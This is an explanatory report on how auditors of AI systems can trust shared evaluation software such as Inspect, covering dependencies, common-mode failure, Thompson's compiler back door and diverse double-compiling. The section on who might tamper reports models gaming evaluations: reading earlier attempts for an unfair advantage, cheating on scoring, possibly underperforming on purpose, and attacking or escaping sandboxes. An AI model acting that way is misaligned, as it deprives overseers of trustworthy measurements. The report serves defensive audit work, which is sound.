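# Trusting the tools of AI evaluation: how auditors can check code that comes from a shared supply chain

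## What an AI audit relies on, and who supplies it

In an AI audit, someone outside the team that built an AI system examines the system or its developer's claims about it. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests that give a model a set of tasks and score its answers, for example by the share of tasks solved. The developer trains the model. An evaluator, who may work for the developer or a separate organisation, runs the tests. An auditor checks whether the resulting claims hold by reading the records, rerunning the tests, or both. One organisation may do two of these jobs.

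Developers, evaluators and auditors all depend on software that they mostly did not write, and they often get it from the same open-source projects, hosting sites and cloud companies. A piece of software's supply chain is everything and everyone it passes through before it runs, from its authors to the sites that distribute it. When all three groups share a supply chain, a single fault can shift all their figures in the same direction, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Agreement between their figures is then not good evidence that the figures are right.

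### From task file to report

An evaluation begins with a file of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, an evaluation toolkit that much of the field uses. AISI's *Tutorial* divides an evaluation into three parts: the dataset holds the questions, the solver gets the model to answer them, and the scorer marks the answers. Real evaluations mostly read the dataset from Hugging Face, a site where people publish models and data, or from a plain data file. Each entry in the dataset usually contains both a question and its correct answer, so anyone who can change the dataset can change the answers used for marking.

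The evaluation harness is the program that gives these tasks to the model, runs the model's actions, collects its answers and records the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the agent harness, or scaffold, which lets a model work over many steps by calling tools. Evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the model and its scaffold together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Developers sometimes help outsiders set up the scaffold. When METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a guide to its Codex harness for outside assessors.

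A model that writes and runs code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that is usually a container started afresh from a stored image of a small computer system. According to AISI, tools, agents and scorers in Inspect can all execute code in the sandbox, so the scorer may mark the model's work in the same place the model did it. The image often comes ready-made. In an example from Meridian Labs, the firm of Inspect's creator JJ Allaire, the evaluation specifies no image and therefore runs on the default one from Daytona, a sandbox vendor. That image includes Python and many common packages, so a team that uses it relies on those packages too.

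A gateway then sends each question to the right company's API (the interface through which programs call a model) and returns the answer. Epoch AI mentions two gateways, LiteLLM and OpenRouter, and Inspect has its own model interface. AISI's engineering playbook, released in June 2026, treats this connection as one of five layers of evaluation infrastructure, and AISI values it because an organisation can audit its calls and control their cost there. The model itself normally runs on the developer's servers. METR had API access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and an API does not show which model files produced its answers.

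The scorer then gives each answer a mark. Fixed code can do this, for example by checking whether the answer contains a secret string. A second model often judges free-text answers. Inspect's standard scorer of this kind uses the model under test to grade its own answers unless the user names another grader, as AISI points out in the tutorial.

The harness writes the inputs, outputs, target answers and scores into a log. AISI's *Log Files* warns people who receive logs from others: "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". Inspect has a function for correcting scores that keeps the old value, the author and the reason, but someone can rewrite the file by other means without leaving that record. Retrying or rescoring a log also runs code that the log names, which puts the auditor's own machine at risk. Inspect records the request IDs that many model providers issue, so an auditor could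 ask the provider to confirm that a call took place. This is a good check on an evaluator but a weak one on a developer, because the developer is often the provider.

The last part of an audit is the report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post.

The table gives the usual arrangement for each layer. Contracts vary, and an auditor can replace a shared part with one of its own.

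| Layer | Usual supplier | Who would use the same copy |
|---|---|---|
| Task files | The test's authors, through a hosting site; for private tests, the evaluator | Public tests: developer, evaluator and auditor. Private tests: the evaluator, and the auditor if given access |
| Evaluation harness | An open-source project, or the developer's own engineers | All three, if the project is open |
| Sandbox image | The test's authors or a cloud vendor | Anyone who runs the test as published |
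| Gateway | An open-source project or a commercial service | Evaluator and auditor; the developer can call its model directly |
| Scorer | The test's authors or the harness project; for a grading model, an AI company | All three, unless the auditor writes a new one |
| Log | The evaluator, whose harness writes it | Evaluator and auditor; the developer if the evaluator shares it |
| Report | The evaluator, sometimes after the developer's review | All three |

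### An invented example: 200 tasks and a silent alarm

In this invented example, a developer uses 200 tasks to test a new model for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks. Company policy requires the developer to add safeguards before release if the model scores 20% (40 tasks) or higher. The model solves 60 tasks (30%), but the scorer reads only the first part of each answer, and 30 of the correct answers are long ones with the solution at the end. The scorer marks those 30 as failures, so the log shows only 30 passes and the report gives a score of 15%, which is too low to trigger the safeguards requirement.

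Even 21 wrong marks would have been enough, since 39 passes out of 200 make 19.5%. If the evaluator and the auditor rerun the tasks with the same scorer, they will get about 15% too, and the file will contain three matching results. Reading answers by hand works much better. The log lists 170 failures, 30 of them wrong. An auditor who draws 20 of those failures at random and marks them again has about a 98% chance of finding at least one error. This assumes that the log contains the model's real answers and that the auditor thinks to check the failures, since every pass in the log is correct and checking the passes would find nothing.

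Faults elsewhere could lead to the same 15%. Someone could replace 30 target answers in the task file or change 30 scores in the finished log. The gateway could also cut the 30 long answers short, and the scorer would then correctly fail the truncated versions. An auditor reading by hand would notice answers that break off mid-sentence, but would miss a false answer key unless they solved the task or found an untouched copy of the key.

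Scoring faults this large have happened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several problems, including that the grading rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after the fixes and with a less restrictive scaffold. Because the scaffold changed at the same time, these two scores don't show how much of the gap came from the grading alone.

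### The vocabulary of the supply chain

*Source code* is the text that programmers write and can read. A *build* turns it into the file that a computer runs, and it is hard to work back from that file to the source code. Anyone who relies on the file must also trust the tools that built it. Ken Thompson showed why in 1984 with a compiler that inserted hidden code into the programs it built.

A *package* is a piece of software prepared for other people to use. A *dependency* is a package that another package needs in order to run. A *registry* is a service from which programs download packages. The main registry for Python, the language of Inspect, is PyPI, the Python Package Index. Installing one package normally brings in its dependencies and theirs in turn, and few users look at the whole list. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google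 white paper, gives the example of Log4j, a Java package that had a severe flaw and was as many as twelve layers down in other software's dependencies.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches a good modern hash. A *signature* is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or account approved a file. It doesn't show whether the approval was wise, and it is of little use once a thief can sign as the owner.

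A *provenance record* is a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced a file. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the file's components, like the ingredients list on a food packet. Chaudhuri and colleagues see the two as complementary, since the SBOM covers what is in a file and the provenance record also covers how it was made.

These documents vary in quality. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion in July 2025 among 12 participants from six US government agencies. The participants complained that different tools still produce different SBOMs for the same software and that some vendors resist handing over a full SBOM. They were equally cautious about developers who vouch for their own working methods, because good methods can still produce unsafe software.

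### Who might tamper

An outside criminal has the widest reach and probably the least interest in the score. A criminal who takes over a maintainer's account or a public registry can put altered code on the machines of everyone who installs the next version. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe malicious models that attackers shared publicly in 2023 and early 2024, some of which could steal data or open a back door on the user's machine. An evaluator's computers are an attractive target for such theft because they hold access keys to several companies' models and perhaps unpublished tests. Even if the attack leaves the reported score unchanged, the evaluator can no longer vouch for it.

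A dishonest developer mainly wants a low score on dangerous capabilities and a high score on safety. It doesn't need to break into anything, because it controls the model behind the API, the model's settings, any scaffold it supplies and its own internal logs. The simplest fraud would be to serve the evaluator a weaker or more docile model than the one on sale, so that even a sound harness would measure the wrong model. One proposed defence is to run the audit inside attested hardware, which uses a hash to identify the program it is running. A developer could also contribute a subtle change to an open-source harness, but the change would be publicly visible and riskier to attempt.

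The auditor, or an evaluator working for the auditor, controls the machine, the software versions, the log and the wording of the report. A dishonest auditor might misuse this control to keep a client or publish a striking result. The need for access to models creates a similar but milder pressure. METR, for example, carries out some of its evaluations in partnership with the developers whose models it measures. An auditor may also be careless, and install whatever version the registry offers that day, leave the default grader in place and never open the transcripts. Developers worry that a program the auditor brings in could leak confidential material.

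The model under test also belongs on this list because, unlike the things tested in other fields, it can interfere with the instruments. It can reach everything inside its sandbox, which may include the scorer's files, and everything outside if the sandbox fails. A model can interfere without planning to. If training has rewarded high scores, it may take any route to one. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts, which had stayed in the environment. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A model that recognised a dangerous-capability test might instead do badly on purpose. AISI says the main concern for its sandboxes is currently accidental damage by agents, but it also runs evaluations of deliberate escape and is researching defences against models that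 might attack the sandbox.

### Tampering, honest error and bad tests

Chaudhuri and colleagues, following the Google engineer Russ Cox, reserve the word "attack" for malicious alteration of software before delivery and use "vulnerability" for flaws that are often unintentional. The equivalent distinction for an audit is between tampering and honest error, and it determines which checks are worth doing. If the programmers of the invented scorer made an honest mistake, their release would have the right hash, a valid signature and a truthful provenance record, but would still wrongly fail 30 answers. Checks of the hash, signature and provenance record compare a file with what its publisher released, so they can reveal a change made on the way to the user but not a mistake that was there from the start. Marking answers again by hand can reveal either problem, but the auditor still won't know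 which one it is.

Even with the code in hand, it can be hard to tell a deliberate fault from a mistake. Participants at the summit of US agencies noted that the most effective way to write a malicious change is to copy a textbook example of a known weakness, because whoever wrote it can always claim it was a mistake. An auditor who finds a fault that favours the developer should therefore correct the score first and be slow to infer a motive.

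Honest mistakes are common enough to explain many odd results. When Epoch AI ran open models through several providers, some returned empty or shortened answers, and others refused requests because of traffic limits, which the experiment counted as failed tasks. One provider did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, so it performed the same at all three levels. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified on two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. The provider faults tended to lower scores, which is a problem in a test of ability and a much worse one in a test for danger, where a low score is taken as a sign of safety.

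An evaluation tool can work correctly and still run a flawed test. Several tasks in METR's own benchmark asked models to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction lost marks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* found errors of construct validity in CORE-Bench, where the score did not measure the ability it was supposed to, and introduced a corrected version. Hashes and signatures don't help with such faults, because an auditor's copy of the original CORE-Bench would have matched the published release, errors included.

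## Inspect: one evaluation toolkit shared across the field

AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. This Python package provides the parts that each team would otherwise have to write, including agents, scorers, sandboxes, a log viewer and connections to more than 20 model providers. A companion package, Inspect Evals, contains over 200 ready-made evaluations. An evaluator can run one of these on any supported model with a single command, and every run produces a log in the same format.

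### Who maintains it and who relies on it

AISI and Meridian Labs are the toolkit's developers, according to its documentation, AISI's *Inspect*. AISI says more than 240 people have contributed code to the toolkit. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains Inspect Evals, although the package page for *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) still lists AISI as the author.

Before that, a group called Arcadia Impact ran Inspect Evals under contract to AISI. In September 2025 it asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a site for charitable funding. The request, *Inspect Evals*, put the team's capacity at the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff for more than 90 evaluations. It listed AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the users. One of the engineers was also contracting with Anthropic, whose models the evaluations measure.

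Two well-known independent evaluators have given up their own harnesses for Inspect. In AISI's announcement of its playbook, a METR engineer calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations, and METR has built Hawk, a cloud platform for running evaluations, on top of it. *Vivaria*, the web page for METR's older tool, recommends Inspect for new projects. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, switched after a three-month trial and says in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it will build all its new evaluations in Inspect. Both moves were sensible for the organisations, but they leave the field with fewer separately written harnesses to compare.

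There is less evidence about AI developers. JJ Allaire's launch post, *Announcing Inspect Evals*, says that frontier labs have contributed to Inspect but doesn't name them. Inspect Evals includes capability tests from Google DeepMind. Anthropic built on Inspect to make Petri, a tool in which one model probes another for bad behaviour. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, according to *AI Safety News*, a trade report from Tech Jacks Solutions. This evidence shows that developers and evaluators work on some of the same code, but not that any developer runs its own pre-release tests on Inspect.

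### The dependencies of one release

Version 0.30.0 of Inspect Evals came out on 23 November 2026. Its package page lists 15 dependencies.

| Package | Version rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| backoff | 2.2.0 or later | Retries failed requests after a wait |
| inspect-evals-utils | exactly 0.2.0 | Helper code for the evaluations, with an option for Hugging Face |
| datasets | 4.8.5 or later | Loads task files, mainly from Hugging Face |
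| huggingface_hub | 1.2.0 or later | Connects to Hugging Face |
| hf_xet | none | Speeds up transfers from Hugging Face |
| httpx | 0.27.0 or later | Sends web requests |
| inspect_ai | 0.3.285 or later | Inspect itself |
| jinja2 | none | Fills in text templates |
| numpy | 1.26.0 or later | Does numerical work |
| pillow | 11.3.0 or later | Handles images |
| pydantic | 2.10.0 or later | Checks that data has the expected form |
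| pyyaml | 5.1.0 or later | Reads settings files in the YAML format |
| requests | 2.32.0 or later | Sends web requests |
| tiktoken | 0.11.0 or later | Splits text into the units that models read |
| toml | 0.10.2 or later | Reads settings files in the TOML format |

Twelve entries set a minimum version but no maximum, two accept any version, and one requires an exact version. When several versions fit, a fresh installation normally takes the newest, even if it came out after the maintainers last ran their tests. The exact entry fixes only the helper package, which may have loose dependencies of its own. Pinning by hash would be stricter because it fixes the contents of the file as well as its version number.

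Three of the packages (datasets, huggingface_hub and hf_xet) come from Hugging Face, and tiktoken comes from OpenAI, so a company whose models are being tested supplies part of the tool. The list also covers only direct dependencies. The May 2026 release of Inspect, *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), has 39 dependencies of its own. Ten of them have no version rule, and only two have an upper version limit.

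The maintainers leave versions open to avoid conflicts between evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that simple pinning created these conflicts once the project had grown to more than 120 evaluations in a single package. If one evaluation requires version 4 of a library and another needs version 5, nobody can install both together.

### Why two installs a week apart can differ

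Inspect changes quickly. It had 126 releases in the year to 20 May 2026, or about one every three days, and another 11 between 6 and 31 October.

Two auditors may run the same install command and still report different scores. Suppose both install version 0.22.0 of Inspect Evals, one on 5 October 2026 and the other on 12 October. That version accepts any Inspect release from 0.3.261 upwards, so the first auditor gets a release from before 6 October and the second gets 0.3.278 or later. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists what changed in between. The 6 October release fixed two standard scorers, exact() and f1(), which had given perfect marks whenever tidying the text reduced the correct answer to an empty string. It also fixed a fault that could make simultaneous requests for different Hugging Face models all run on the model and settings of the first request. Another release, on 9 October, changed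 the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baseline scores may shift.

Auditors who stay on an old version of Inspect can miss security fixes and support for new models. Support for Google's Gemini 4 Argon arrived on 14 October, so an evaluator who had frozen Inspect before then might have had trouble testing that model. Two releases at the end of October addressed a danger in opening other people's logs, which remains in older versions. By default, Inspect no longer runs code named in a log when an auditor edits the log or recomputes its results, and its rescoring command no longer loads a scorer file just because the log names it.

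Inspect's users are spread across many versions. According to pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*, a page of download counts, the most popular version accounted for 6.2% of downloads over three months. The counts include automated traffic, so they are a poor measure of the number of users. This spread gives some protection against a newly introduced fault, which reaches only those who have updated, but not against an old fault that every version contains.

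A lockfile prevents drift by listing the exact version of every package the installer chose, including dependencies of dependencies, and usually a hash of each file. Inspect's repository contains one for people who work on its code, but an ordinary installation from PyPI doesn't use it. An auditor therefore has to make a lockfile on the first installation and give it to anyone who wants to repeat the work. The second installation will then match the first, including any faults in the packages.

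The run log helps an auditor find out what ran. AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference for the log format, defines fields for package versions, the dataset's name and location, the sandbox, the scorers and their settings. Another field holds the Git commit, an identifier that Git (the standard system for tracking changes to source code) computes from the files and their history. A further field records whether the code had changes that weren't saved as a commit, but not what they were. For packages, the log gives version numbers but no file hashes, so an auditor can't use it to confirm that two machines ran identical files. The format also doesn't require the package list to cover every dependency.

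Inspect Evals also gives each task a version number, which appears in the log and is meant to change whenever results stop being comparable. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* demonstrates this with MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The same model won a medal in 31.8% of competitions under version 4 and 18.2% under version 3. The guide attributes the gap to version 4's longer time limit, but the standard errors are 9.9 and 8.2 points, so the gap is about as large as its own standard error and could easily be chance. The example is still evidence that the old version can be installed.

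### Who may change the code

Volunteers wrote much of Inspect Evals. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes five-week rounds in which one technical project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. The manager and another volunteer reviewed each plan and each draft before the final submission.

The project stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026. By 25 September, when *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out, only pre-approved contributors could submit any code. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it for the maintainers to review. The notice gives no reason for the rule. The rule makes it harder for a stranger to slip in a harmful change, but it also leaves fixes dependent on a small group.

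New evaluations now stay in their authors' own repositories, and a public register links to them. Inspect Evals requires each entry to give the full 40-character identifier of one commit. An automated check confirms that the commit exists, and maintainers can't waive it. For new entries and important changes, the code is also read by Anthropic's model Claude, which may later be tested with these same evaluations. Claude looks for problems such as code that steals passwords or keys, and settings that would let model-written code run outside the sandbox. Maintainers can waive Claude's objections.

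The commit fixes the evaluation's own code, but users install the dependencies separately, and the register doesn't require authors to provide a lockfile. Two people can therefore run the same commit with different library versions.

### Common-mode failure, and what sharing gives in return

A second audit can be a much weaker check if it shares a component with the first, because one fault can affect both (a common-mode failure). Suppose, for illustration, that two audits each have a 2% chance of containing a hidden tool fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that both audits have one is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04% (one in 2,500). If 1.5 percentage points of each 2% instead come from a component that both audits use, the chance is 1.5% plus a tiny amount for separate faults. That is about one in 67, nearly 38 times as high. A third audit with the same component hardly changes this figure.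 With three fully independent audits, the chance that all of them have a fault would be 0.0008%.

Two organizations can share code even if they install it from different places. Cybench is a set of hacking tasks from security competitions. An AISI researcher reports on the Manifund page that CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. If the British and American institutes got the same Cybench score, the agreement could come partly from shared code.

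The case for sharing is still strong. Allaire argues that organisations used to write their benchmarks in isolation, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. Apollo Research had found it painful to convert its evaluations for partners who used other frameworks, and thought secure sandboxes in particular were better built once, by many people together. It also expected drawbacks, such as less control over design and slower development of new features. A shared tool also makes scores easier to compare, since differences between harnesses no longer get mixed up with differences between models.

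More users also find more faults. An AISI engineer says bug reports from Inspect Evals users have helped guide the development of Inspect itself. When AISI fixed exact() and f1(), it announced the fix publicly, so anyone with old results could check whether the fault had affected them. A company that finds the same mistake in a private harness can correct it without telling anyone.

If many reviewers cut the risk in the shared component from 1.5% to 0.3%, the total risk in each audit falls from 2% to about 0.8%. The chance that both audits fail is then 0.3%, which is still more than seven times the chance for two independent audits with the original, worse tools. Sharing therefore improves each audit but reduces the value of a second opinion. An auditor whose job is to give a second opinion has more reason than most to replace at least one important shared part.

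But review by many users has limits. The Manifund request reports that users distrusted some implementations enough to run their own quality checks, duplicating work that sharing was supposed to save. It also describes evaluations whose behavior changed unnoticed after a dependency changed.

### Whether a second program is independent

The calculation assumed that separately written tools fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and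 Leveson accepted it.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 joint failures, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence with high statistical confidence.

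By their figures, two programs picked at random both fail on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for one program alone. A second program would therefore expose more than 98% of the first one's failures. If the programs had failed independently, joint failures would have been about 36 times rarer.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 that programs written by people who never speak to each other can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two separately written programs then both fail on that input with probability p². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of p, so joint failures are more common than they would be if failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard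 and each program fails on half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. Scorers also have hard inputs, such as very long answers or numbers rounded differently from the answer key, and two programmers may easily mishandle the same ones.

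Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed the method of running several program versions side by side, objected to the experiment, as did his colleagues. They said that the programmers were inexperienced students, that the programs had too little testing and that the experiment lacked the strict rules his method called for. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that extra versions were useless. Their reply is convincing on that point, but the critics may still be right that professional teams under stricter rules would share fewer faults. We also can't derive a correction factor for AI audits from one student exercise.

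The result gives auditors a reason to use a second scorer written from scratch, but its agreement with the first wouldn't be conclusive. Someone who hasn't read the first scorer should write the second. If both writers use the same AI coding assistant, they may get the same mistakes from it. This is a realistic worry because Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages the use of coding agents, although it requires a person to review and test their code. A second scorer also can't detect errors in anything it shares with the first, such as the answer key or the model's API.

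### Shared vendors and hosts

Companies can share a testing firm as well as a toolkit. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, ran tests for both Meta and Google in 2026. If a testing firm reuses its test environment, one wrong setting can affect every client's results, so even results from competitors may not be separate evidence. An auditor who compares results from different developers should ask who ran the tests and on what equipment.

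Companies with a stake in AI models own or are buying the sites that host the code and data. Inspect's repositories are on GitHub, and the register accepts only public GitHub repositories. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia, the chip maker, had confirmed on 3 September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave the site open. Nvidia also publishes AI models, so the purchase would give a developer control of the site from which evaluators download many of their tests.

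There is no evidence that either owner has altered an evaluation, and an open change to a popular dataset would be easy to notice. But many evaluations load whatever version of a dataset the host currently offers. The first example in Inspect's documentation loads factual questions from a Hugging Face account without specifying a revision. If the account holder corrected or replaced an answer, the next run would use the new one. Anyone who had kept a hash of the file from the first run could detect the change, no matter who owned the site by then.

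## Thompson's compiler attack and the double-compiling test

The main tool in a build is usually the compiler, which translates the source code. The compiler was itself built by an earlier compiler, so an auditor who trusts one compiler is also trusting its ancestors. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, discussed this problem in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes how to hide code in a compiler without leaving a trace in any source file. This is now called a trusting-trust attack.

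### The attack in three steps

Thompson began with the old student exercise of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. His version stores most of its text as a list of characters and prints the list twice, first as data and then as ordinary text. Such programs matter for the attack because another program can write them and because they can include any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest.

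The second step concerns a quirk of compilers written in their own language. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and the compiler has to replace it with the right character number. Thompson's C compiler was itself written in C, and its source gave that number only as `\n`. This circular definition worked because the compiled file already in use contained the number and passed it on to each new version. To add `\v`, for a vertical tab, a programmer had to write the number 11 into the source, build the compiler and install it. The programmer could then replace the 11 with `\v` and build again, after which the number existed only in the compiled file. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

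In the third step, Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it so that it accepted a password of Thompson's as well as the user's own. The other recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces into the new copy, using the self-copying method from the first step. Thompson built this altered compiler once and installed it as the official one. He then deleted both pieces from the source, where anyone who glanced at it would have noticed the back door. Compiling the clean source with the official compiler still produced a compiler that contained both pieces and put the back door into every login program it built.

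A reviewer who reads all the source code of the login program and the compiler won't find the attack, because both sources are clean. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source doesn't help either, because the altered compiler is used to compile it. Ordinary tests are also likely to miss the attack, because the hidden code acts on only two programs. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead, and that hidden code would be harder to find at lower levels.

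Thompson said he had first read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system. He couldn't trace the report and listed it as "Unknown Air Force Document". It was a 1974 security evaluation by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who had noted that the Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a trap door in it could survive recompilation.

Accounts differ on what happened when Thompson tried the attack on colleagues at Bell Labs. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that he fooled another group there with the altered compiler and that nobody ever detected it. A set of online notes, *Trusting Trust*, reports instead that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes are second-hand, so they don't settle which account is right.

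### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler, of the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, developed a test for the attack and published it in 2005 in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. He credits the idea to a very short 1998 post by Henry Spencer. His 2009 dissertation added a formal proof and a trial on a large compiler.

The test needs the suspect compiler A, its source code S and a second compiler T from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, it goes like this:

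1. Compile S with A. The output should be identical to A. If it isn't, the tester is missing some detail of how A was built.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B.
3. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If c(S, X) stands for the result of compiling S with X, the test is whether A = c(S, c(S, T)).

The second round of compiling makes the comparison possible. A and B come from different compilers, so their bytes will almost certainly differ, and it is very hard to show that two different files do the same thing. But they share the same source, so they should behave the same. Wheeler compares this to a short program that prints 2+2. Two compilers will turn it into different files, but both files print 4. A compiler's output is another compiled file, so if A and B both do what S specifies, they will turn S into identical files.

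Now suppose that A contains Thompson's two pieces of code. A will pass step 1, because it inserts the same pieces into its own copy. But S doesn't contain them, and nothing should cause T to add them, so they will be missing from B and C. The comparison in step 4 will fail.

Many compilers were built with an older version or with a different compiler, which Wheeler calls the parent. For those, the tester uses T to compile the parent's source in step 2, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the suspect's source in step 3.

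### What a match and a mismatch prove

Wheeler's proof rests on several assumptions. Compilation must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The tester must have the right source and the settings used for the original build. T must handle the programming language as the source requires, which can be a problem if the source uses non-standard features. Neither T nor the machine running the test can contain hidden code that affects this compilation. T can still be slow, have bugs or contain malicious code aimed at something else.

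If these assumptions hold, a match proves that the compiler does what its source specifies and nothing else. The source itself could still be harmful or incorrect, so someone has to read it, but what they find now applies to the file that runs.

A mismatch proves only that at least one assumption is false. The cause may be an attack, a wrong setting, a date stored in the file or an ordinary bug, and finding out which can take a long time. The auditor therefore has a reason to investigate but not yet enough evidence to accuse anyone.

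An attacker who can change source code can get around the test by putting the hidden code into the source of one release and removing it from the next. If the tampered release compiles its successor, the successor may carry the hidden code even though its own source is clean. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and advises running the test on every release before using it as a compiler.

The other way to evade the test is to put the same hidden code into T. Wheeler argues that this is hard because the attacker doesn't know which compiler the tester will use as T. The tester could pick an old one that predates the suspect compiler, or write a private one, which would only need to compile one program. Suppose there are ten suitable compilers and an attacker has altered three of them. A compiler picked at random has a 30% chance of being altered. If the tester runs the test with three different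 compilers picked at random, the chance that all three are altered is 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8, or about 0.8%.

Wheeler gives two reasons why his argument mostly holds despite Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict. First, his test has only one input, the source being compiled, while the programs in the experiment had to agree on a million different inputs. Second, the students who wrote those programs made the same honest mistakes, but two teams are very unlikely to write the same self-copying back door by accident. He accepts that two compilers could share an ordinary bug that the test would miss. His argument is sound for deliberate attacks if the two compilers have separate histories.

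### The compilers Wheeler tested

Wheeler first tried the test on tcc, a small C compiler, using GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, as the second compiler. The files didn't match at first, and after much searching he found two causes. A bug in tcc's handling of certain numbers made it choose longer machine instructions than necessary, although they had the same effect. Also, tcc stored some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and left the other two bytes holding whatever was already in memory. Once he had worked around both problems, the files were identical.

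This trial shows how sensitive the test is, but it isn't good evidence that tcc was clean. Wheeler used GCC as the second compiler and had also used it to build the first tcc in the series, so hidden code in GCC could have reached both sides of the comparison.

For the second trial he used two small Lisp compilers by the researcher Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one with a working trusting-trust attack. Both compiled a factorial program correctly, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. The clean compiler passed the test and the malicious one failed. The differences between the malicious compiler and the version the test produced included the text of a login program, which no normal compiler would contain.

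The third trial was on GCC, with Intel's C compiler as the second compiler. Again the files differed at first. One reason was that GCC stores the name of the folder where it was built. Another reason took much longer to find. GCC's instructions describe a build in several stages, each using the compiler from the stage before, but the build copied one library from the first stage to the second instead of recompiling it. The finished compiler therefore contained code generated by two different compilers. After Wheeler corrected the build, all the files matched.

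Wheeler wanted to test the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. He couldn't rebuild it, even with help from an engineer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, because Fedora hadn't kept enough information. Instead, he built and tested his own copy of GCC 3.0.4, choosing that version partly because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile several newer ones. His trials therefore didn't clear any compiler that the public was using, though they show that the test works on a full-size compiler and can catch a real attack.

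### Bootstrappable builds

Wheeler's test checks an existing compiler. Bootstrappable builds remove the need for one by starting from a program small enough for a person to read and building everything else from source, including the compiler. GNU Guix, a free-software project that distributes a version of Linux, has made substantial progress towards this.

Guix once started from about 250 MB of ready-made programs, which it called "practically non-auditable". It halved that amount, then reduced it again to about 60 MB. In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that more than 22,000 packages traced back to a 357-byte program.

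That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte that each pair stands for. Its own source is a commented list of such pairs, so a person can check all 357 bytes against the list by hand. Guix counts the program as source code for this reason. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which includes a more complete C compiler and an interpreter of about 5,000 lines. Mes builds tcc, the compiler from Wheeler's first trial. Tcc is then used to build an old version of GCC, which is used to build newer ones.

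The chain had gaps when Guix announced it. Guix still used a ready-made program of about 25 MiB, more than 73,000 times the size of the seed, to direct the first builds. The method worked only on x86 processors, although versions for ARM and RISC-V were planned. The Linux kernel was also an open question, and the chain doesn't check the processor.

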